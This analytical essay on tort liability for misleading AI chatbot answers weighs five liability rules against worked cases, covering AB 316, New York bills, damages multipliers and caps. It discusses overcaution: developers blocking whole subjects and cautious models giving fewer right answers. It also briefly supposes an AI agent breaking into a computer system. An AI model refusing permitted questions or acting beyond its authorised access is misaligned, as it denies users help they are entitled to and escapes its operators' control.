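Deliberate wrongdoing by a user is more likely to break the chain of causation. According to Slaughter and May, the UK taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable for misuse by a bad actor unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer should have prevented the misuse. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI uses similar reasoning in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned. But when a misled user does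 what the answer recommended, the developer can hardly call that decision unforeseeable.

### California's AB 316

A developer might also try to argue that the AI system is the intervening actor because nobody chose its words. Deka Chambers describes an analogy with children, who have limited autonomy and whose acts do not usually break the chain of causation, even when deliberate.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from making that argument. They can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". That phrase suggests that a jury may assign a share of fault to the optician but not to the chatbot, which some of the mock jurors wanted to blame.

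TechNet, an industry group, opposed the bill because it thought the ban would remove arguments about foreseeability and user error and so risk imposing strict liability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *AB 316* (2025) that the bill does not change the basis for liability and only removes a theoretical defence that no one seems to have used in California. According to the Senate's analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), amendments on 2 September clarified which defences and evidence remain available, and the enacted text answers most of TechNet's objection.

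The Assembly committee's analysis, written before the amendments, quoted colleagues who expected the bill to prevent defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably. The final law, however, expressly lets defendants present evidence on foreseeability. A developer may not argue that the model acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have predicted the answer. These arguments are nearly the same, so the boundary between them is difficult to draw.

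Much therefore depends on what must be foreseeable. Yao notes that a developer cannot predict which false answer a model will give to a new question, and that some scholars would ask only whether errors of that general kind were foreseeable. This broader test seems right for false answers, because developers know some of their models' answers will be wrong. Yao accepts that it helps establish a duty of care but thinks it does little to divide fault among several parties.

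In the man's case, AB 316 would prevent the developer from blaming the model. The developer could still argue that he would have stayed at home anyway and that the optician should have sent him to hospital. His chance of having kept his sight would still be 42%.

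## Testing five complete rules on the same cases

The man with the damaged eye gets nothing under one rule and $500,000 under another, on the same evidence. Other claimants would rank those rules differently, so a legislature that tests a proposal only on its most sympathetic case can easily choose a bad rule. Most proposals and existing laws on misleading outputs resemble one of five rules.

1. Proved reliance: a person can recover if she shows that she reasonably believed the false output, acted on it and lost something as a result.
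2. Presumed reliance: the court assumes that everyone who received a material false output relied on it, and the company can try to prove otherwise.
3. Loss only: a person can recover any loss that the false output caused her, whether or not she believed it.
4. Product liability: the company pays for a physical injury that a defect in its system caused, even if it was careful.
5. No individual proof: a regulator can penalise the company, or everyone who received the output can collect a fixed sum, without evidence that anyone believed it or lost money.

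The first three rules usually also require the company to have been careless. We assume that every claimant can prove carelessness, although Liang could not in Hangzhou.

Five disputes show most clearly how the rules differ. An airline's chatbot misstates a refund rule, and a passenger overpays by $650, much as Moffatt did. A chatbot tells the man with the detaching retina to rest. A search summary wrongly reports that a roofing contractor is under investigation, and customers go elsewhere, as Wolf River says its customers did. A travel website's assistant tells thousands of people that a hotel chain lets guests cancel for free, when the chain charges $20. A woman installs an unvented heater on a chatbot's advice, and the fumes put her upstairs neighbour in hospital.

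| Case | Proved reliance | Presumed reliance | Loss only | Product liability | No individual proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund rule | $650 if trusting the chatbot was reasonable | $650 unless the airline shows the passenger knew the real rule | $650, even with an unread link to the correct page | Nothing | A correction, a penalty or a fixed sum |
| Delayed eye care | $500,000 if he would probably have got care in time | $500,000 if the presumption covers what he would otherwise have done | Same proof of causation, but no need to show his trust was reasonable | $500,000 if a defect caused the delay | Far less than his loss |
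| False accusation | Nothing, if the claimant must have relied | Nothing, unless the presumption covers customers | The sales it can link to the summary | Nothing | A correction, and money only if the statute protects the subject |
| Cancellation fee | $20 each, so few sue | $20 for every reader | $20 for each guest who lost it | Nothing | A penalty, or a fixed sum for every reader |
| Poisoned neighbour | Nothing, if the claimant must have relied | Her loss, if the presumption covers the heater's buyer | Her loss | Her loss, if a defect caused the answer | A penalty, and usually nothing for her |

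Only the loss-only rule could compensate all five claimants for what they actually lost. But it helps least where the evidence is weakest. The man with the damaged eye can probably show that he trusted the answer, but will struggle to show that he would have gone to hospital without it. He still has to prove that under the loss-only rule, which removes only the need to prove reliance.

A presumption can fill the gap only if it covers both his belief in the answer and what he would otherwise have done. A statute that only requires courts to "presume reliance" leaves unclear whether the presumption covers both, and $500,000 depends on that.

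Whether the contractor and the neighbour can recover also depends on the rule's wording. Both lose if claimants must have relied on the output themselves. If anyone's reliance is enough, as the US Supreme Court reasoned in the tax lien case, both can sue, and courts then need another way to limit the number of claimants, such as proximate cause.

### One error and 100,000 users

The table shows who can win, but a company deciding how much to spend on accuracy cares about the total it expects to pay. Suppose the travel website has 100,000 users. Of these, 60,000 read the false statement about cancelling, and 18,000 cancel a booking because of it and lose $20 each, so the true loss is $360,000. Testing that would have caught the error costs $200,000, which is less than the loss it prevents, so it is worth buying.

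| Rule and claimants | Company pays | Multiple of the true loss | Is testing cheaper for the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | $0 | 0 | No |
| Proved reliance, 1% of the 18,000 sue | $3,600 | 0.01 | No |
| Loss only, records identify all 18,000 | $360,000 | 1 | Yes |
| Presumed reliance, all 60,000 readers, nothing rebutted | $1.2 million | 3.3 | Yes |
| Fixed sum of $500 for all 60,000 readers | $30 million | 83 | Yes |

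Under individual suits, the company saves $196,400 by skipping the tests, and its users lose $360,000. Economists call this under-deterrence, meaning that the law gives the company too little reason to prevent harm.

The last three rules all give the company reason to buy the tests, but the choice among them still matters because testing does not catch every error. Suppose there is still a 5% chance that an error of the same size gets through. The expected harm is $18,000, while the expected bill is $60,000 under the unrebutted presumption and $1.5 million under fixed sums. The fixed sums would over-deter the company. It would pay $1 million for another round of review that prevents $18,000 of expected harm, or it would stop answering questions about fees, and users would lose the correct answers as well.

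Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that if a company must pay whether or not it was careful, damages below the harm produce too little care, and damages above it produce too much care and too little of the activity. If only careless companies pay, damages above the harm distort behavior less, because a company can avoid them by taking the care the court expects. But when courts misjudge care, companies spend more on it than they should to avoid being found careless. Nobody has settled how much testing a chatbot needs, so damages above the harm would probably distort behavior even under a fault rule.

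The incentives are worse when the company keeps the money. If the hotel chain's own chatbot had made the mistake, the chain would have collected the $360,000. Refunding all of it would put the chain back where it started, so it would still have no financial reason to spend $200,000 on prevention. That might be acceptable if refunds were automatic, but if guests have to sue, there is a good case for making the chain pay more than it collected.

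### Multiplying damages

The standard answer to under-deterrence is to raise the award when few victims sue. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award more than the harm if, and only if, the wrongdoer has a significant chance of escaping liability. If h is the harm and q is the probability that the company has to pay for it, the right award is h/q. The company then expects to pay q × (h/q) = h.

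If 1% of the 18,000 guests sue, q is 0.01 and the multiplier is 100. Each successful guest would receive $2,000 for a $20 loss, and the company would pay 180 × $2,000 = $360,000, which equals the harm it caused.

However, a guest who would never sue over $20 might well sue over $2,000. If 5% do, the company pays $1.8 million, five times the harm. The correct multiplier depends on how many people sue, which depends on the multiplier. If the suits become a class action for all 18,000 guests, the company pays $36 million. A judge deciding the first case can't know which of these will happen.

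Fixed sums have the same problem. If readers have to sue individually and 1% do, the company pays 600 × $500 = $300,000, which is fairly close to the true loss, even though $500 looks absurd for a reader who may have lost nothing. The $30 million bill comes from combining the fixed sum with a class action. New York does not allow class actions for minimum statutory damages unless the statute provides for them. The US Supreme Court held in Shady Grove v. Allstate (2010) that federal courts need not follow that ban, so a state legislature can't fully prevent the combination this way.

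The multiplier may also be unnecessary. Richard Craswell argues in *Deterrence and Damages* that other remedies can deter just as well when enforcement is patchy, often with much smaller payments. In the hotel example, if buying the $200,000 tests protects a company from liability, damages only have to make skipping the tests more expensive than buying them. With 180 claimants, awards of about $1,112 each would do that, and $2,000 would be more than enough. Lower awards also attract fewer opportunistic claims. However, a court needs a good estimate of what the precaution costs, and the company has an incentive to exaggerate it.

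Polinsky and Shavell's test gives results in the other cases that differ from ordinary intuition about who deserves punishment. The contractor will eventually notice the false summary and has a strong motive to sue, so there is little reason for extra damages, however outrageous the accusation. The neighbour's injury is severe, but the better argument for a multiplier is that she may never find out that a chatbot recommended the heater, and most people in her position would not know whom to sue. Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that punitive damages punish companies effectively, because shareholders and customers often bear the cost instead of the employees responsible.

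### The case for narrow liability

Tyler Tone of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, makes the fullest argument for narrow liability in an article published by the Free Speech Center. He starts from New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), where an Alabama jury had awarded an official $500,000 over an advertisement containing factual errors. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment limits damages awards because they are government action, and that speakers need room for honest mistakes.

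Tone thinks AI developers need that room more than newspapers do, because a developer cannot read a model's answers in advance the way an editor can read every sentence before printing it. A developer facing wide liability would therefore block whole subjects. It would block the most useful questions first, such as those about a possible tooth cavity, bathroom chemicals or a leaking roof, because people act on the answers. Tone cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

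Precedent also supports Tone. Besides the mushroom case, Winter v. Putnam, American courts have rejected suits over suicides that families blamed on Dungeons & Dragons and on an Ozzy Osbourne song, and a suit over bad instructions in a metalsmithing book. He would treat a chatbot's general information like a book or a conversation with a stranger, and let adults decide what to believe.

AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* points out that users, such as patients and tenants, also lose when they cannot get the information they asked for. Oliver Roberts, a law professor writing for Bloomberg Government, expects the burden to fall hardest on people who can't afford a lawyer. According to *The Listener's First Amendment*, the judge in *Garcia* accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' free-speech rights, although she declined to decide whether the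 output was speech. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court will review that ruling.

Making a developer pay for all the harm its errors cause could lead it to withdraw answers that benefit users overall. Suppose a free chatbot gives a million correct health answers a month, each worth $2 to the user, and its errors cause $500,000 of harm. Users are $1.5 million better off overall. If the developer earns ten cents per answer, it takes in $100,000, far less than the $500,000 it would have to pay. It would stop answering health questions, and everyone would be worse off except the people the errors would have hurt.

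#### Replies

Sullivan required public officials to prove knowledge or recklessness, but private people can still sue careless newspapers. Lyons (2026) similarly argues in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that many chatbot outputs deserve First Amendment protection, but that the law can still reach some content, such as demonstrably false statements. Eugene Volokh notes on The Volokh Conspiracy that the Supreme Court has accepted some suits over merely careless falsehoods because it saw "no constitutional value in false statements of fact".

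The Court later qualified that in United States v. Alvarez (2012), when it struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal, partly because the law did not require that the lie harm anyone. The free speech objection is therefore strongest against penalties and fixed sums that require no proof of loss. FIRE raises it against New York's S 5668, a bill that would fine providers for "misleading" replies that result in any demonstrable harm to the user. FIRE says the bill would let the government punish speech it considers false. The objection is much weaker against a passenger who wants her $650 back, because the airline was describing its own prices and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

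Tone relies on readers to judge what they read, which also leaves out people who never read anything. An adult who asks about mushrooms can weigh the answer, but the neighbour never saw one, and the contractor could not stop customers from believing the summary. Even for users, the comparison with a stranger is weak when the service has stored months of their medical history and charges a subscription.

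The worry about refusals is the hardest to answer, because models that avoid wrong answers tend to give fewer right ones. On the Artificial Analysis test of hard factual questions, Gemini 4 Argon gives about 10 fewer wrong answers per 100 than Claude Fable 5.2, but also 31 fewer right ones. These are different models, so caution is not the only reason for the gap. On those figures, though, the more cautious model is better only where a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good, which is plausible for drug doses but not for film trivia. A liability rule that puts the same pressure on developers in both areas will produce too many refusals about films or too few about drugs. Requiring proof of carelessness reduces the problem, since the developer pays only for errors it could have prevented at reasonable cost.

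Tone concedes that the speech argument may not cover everything. He would leave the harm to ordinary tort law when an AI agent breaks into a computer system. The same model can answer questions and take actions, so courts would have to decide in each case whether the claim is about something the system said or something it did.

### The case for wide liability

Schneier and Sanders's central argument is that excusing companies from paying for a chatbot's mistakes would reward them for replacing people with a less reliable method. Suppose a company's human staff answer a customer's question for $5, including 50 cents to compensate for mistakes. A chatbot answers it for $1, but its mistakes cost customers an average of $6 per answer. The chatbot is worse overall, at $7 against $5, but if the company does not have to pay for the mistakes, it saves $4 per answer by dismissing the staff.

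Schneier and Sanders accept that some AI services would disappear as a result, but argue that liability can also help the industry. They point to the agents that Visa and OpenAI are building to make purchases for users, and ask why anyone would trust such an agent if Visa would not take responsibility for a purchase the user did not want.

Lawyers for injured users such as Winters can also argue from product safety. Product liability exists because a buyer cannot inspect a complicated product, while the manufacturer can test it and insure against the injuries that remain. This is at least as true of a chatbot as of a car. Under strict liability, the court also doesn't have to decide how much care was enough. Dickinson generally prefers existing law to new statutes. He considers strict liability for physical harm possible and perhaps even desirable because it would reduce litigation costs,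 but he notes that courts have mostly moved towards requiring fault.

#### Replies

The comparison with human workers is an argument against special protection for AI, but it supports less than its proponents suggest, because it fits proved reliance with a fault requirement better than strict liability. A doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis has not committed malpractice unless a competent doctor would have done better. If companies should answer for chatbots as they do for employees, a careful company whose chatbot makes an unlucky error should usually pay nothing.

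Losing some services is also easier to defend than losing others. Searchers would still have the links if they lost Google's summaries, but many tenants would have nothing if they lost a chatbot's legal information, because they could never afford the human lawyer that Schneier and Sanders have in mind. For those tenants, the comparison in the staff example would be between the chatbot and no answer.

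Strict liability would save less in litigation costs for advice than for exploding bottles. In the case of the damaged eye, the parties would still have to litigate the expensive question of what the man would have done after a different answer.

As for trust, a company's voluntary promise to cover its agent's mistakes may not be enough, even though users who cared would pay for it. In Shavell's analysis of warranties, people who underestimate a risk see little value in a guarantee against it, so they choose the cheaper product without one. Participants in the experiments readily accepted wrong answers, which suggests that users are more likely to underestimate the risk than to overestimate it.

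### A presumption with a cap

Since each rule fails on some of the cases, legislatures will probably combine them, and each combination gives somebody a new way to cheat.

A cap on damages, like Ontario's for investors, would limit the overpayment that a presumption causes. If the travel website's assistant brings in $250,000 a year and the law caps damages at twice that, the company's exposure falls from $1.2 million to $500,000. That is still more than the true loss and well above the cost of the tests.

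The same cap is far too low for a worse error. If the hotel chain charged $500 for cancelling, the 18,000 guests would lose $9 million, and the company would have little reason to spend more than $500,000 to prevent it. Shavell argues more generally that a ceiling on damages leads to too little care. A company could also put the assistant into a subsidiary with almost no revenue, so that a cap of twice the subsidiary's revenue would be almost nothing. The law can prevent this by counting everything the group sells through the service.

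Once losses reach the cap, the company owes nothing for further victims, so it saves nothing by correcting the error. The cap should therefore not cover losses that occur after the company learns of the error. Claimants' lawyers can also get around a cap by describing one false answer as several, or by filing suits in several states and claiming the full amount in each. Applying one cap to each error across all suits would prevent this, but courts would have to decide whether two differently worded answers are the same error.

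The presumption depends on chat records. Yao suggests that missing or selective logs could justify shifting the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. Otherwise, a company could defeat a claim by deleting the records. But the shift might also lead some people to claim falsely that they received the wrong answer in a conversation that is no longer on record. Requiring some independent evidence, such as a cancellation made while the error was live, would exclude most of these false claims.

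### Higher payments that claimants do not keep

The multiplier attracts too many suits because the claimant collects the whole award. The law can separate what the company pays from what the claimant receives. The travel company might pay $2,000 for each successful claim, of which the guest keeps $200 and the state takes $1,800. The guest has a modest reason to sue, and the company still pays enough to make testing worthwhile. Georgia already does something similar by taking 75% of punitive damages in product liability cases.

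But the guest and the company can leave out the state by settling before judgment. If they settle for $1,000, the guest gains $800 and the company saves $1,000. Courts would have to approve settlements to prevent this, which is expensive for a claim about a $20 fee. Paying guests very little also gives them less reason to save the evidence the case depends on.

### Public penalties alongside private claims

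Another combination leaves deterrence to a regulator and lets individuals sue only for what they lost. New York's S7263 has moved towards enforcement by a regulator. As first drafted, it let harmed users sue for actual damages, and for legal fees if the violation was wilful. The amended bill, S7263-A (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2025), has no private claim, although its title still refers to liability for damages. Only the attorney general could sue, for an injunction and up to $15,000 a day.

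The amended bill also applies only to knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional. This addresses much of Roberts's complaint that the first draft went far beyond impersonation, and it is close to his alternative, a narrow law against false claims of a licence.

A daily penalty gives companies a reason to correct errors quickly. For the travel website's error, a penalty of $15,000 a day would exceed the cost of the tests after two weeks and equal the true loss after 24 days. But if an error harmed all 18,000 guests in one afternoon, the company would pay only $15,000. A small clinic would also face the same maximum as the largest developer.

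S7263-A excuses an operator when a user intentionally circumvents the terms of service. This sensibly protects operators from people who trick chatbots into misbehaving, but it also gives operators a reason to write terms that forbid asking for medical or legal advice, and then to treat anyone who asked as having circumvented them. Limiting the defence to users who defeat a technical safeguard would close most of that gap.

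Public enforcement can produce very large sums, such as the $18 billion settlement over children's safety that Meta agreed to in August 2026, which resolved claims by nearly every state, according to Levy. But regulators choose their cases, and an attorney general who can pursue Meta is unlikely to spend a year on a $360,000 hotel error. An official seeking re-election may also choose a company because it is unpopular rather than because it caused the most harm. Keeping a private claim for proven losses gives victims another route when the state does not act, but a company could then pay twice for the same harm unless courts subtract any refunds it has already made from the penalty.

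### Different rules for injuries and financial losses

A legislature could also apply product liability to physical injuries and require proof of reliance for financial losses. The neighbour could then recover without proving carelessness, and the travel website would not be liable for every loss on a hotel booking. Claimants would have a reason to present financial losses as injuries, for example by claiming that a lost deposit had made them ill. Developers would have a reason to refuse health questions but not investment questions, even where the financial harm was larger.

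The rule must also determine who pays. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the 2026 Colorado law that replaced the state's AI Act divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in discrimination cases about important decisions influenced by automated systems. Suppose a court took a similar approach to the neighbour's $80,000 injury, assigning 75% of the fault to a small heater shop that ran the chatbot and 25% to the model's developer. If each pays only its own share and the shop has no money, she receives $20,000. Developers could protect themselves by licensing risky uses to companies with few assets.

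Shavell discusses two remedies for wrongdoers who cannot pay. The law can make a richer party with some control over the risk pay instead, which here would mean the developer paying the shop's $60,000. It can also require the shop to carry insurance. That works well if the insurer can see how the shop tests its chatbot and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, careful and careless shops pay the same premium, and the requirement may leave the shop with even less reason to check what its chatbot tells people about heaters.
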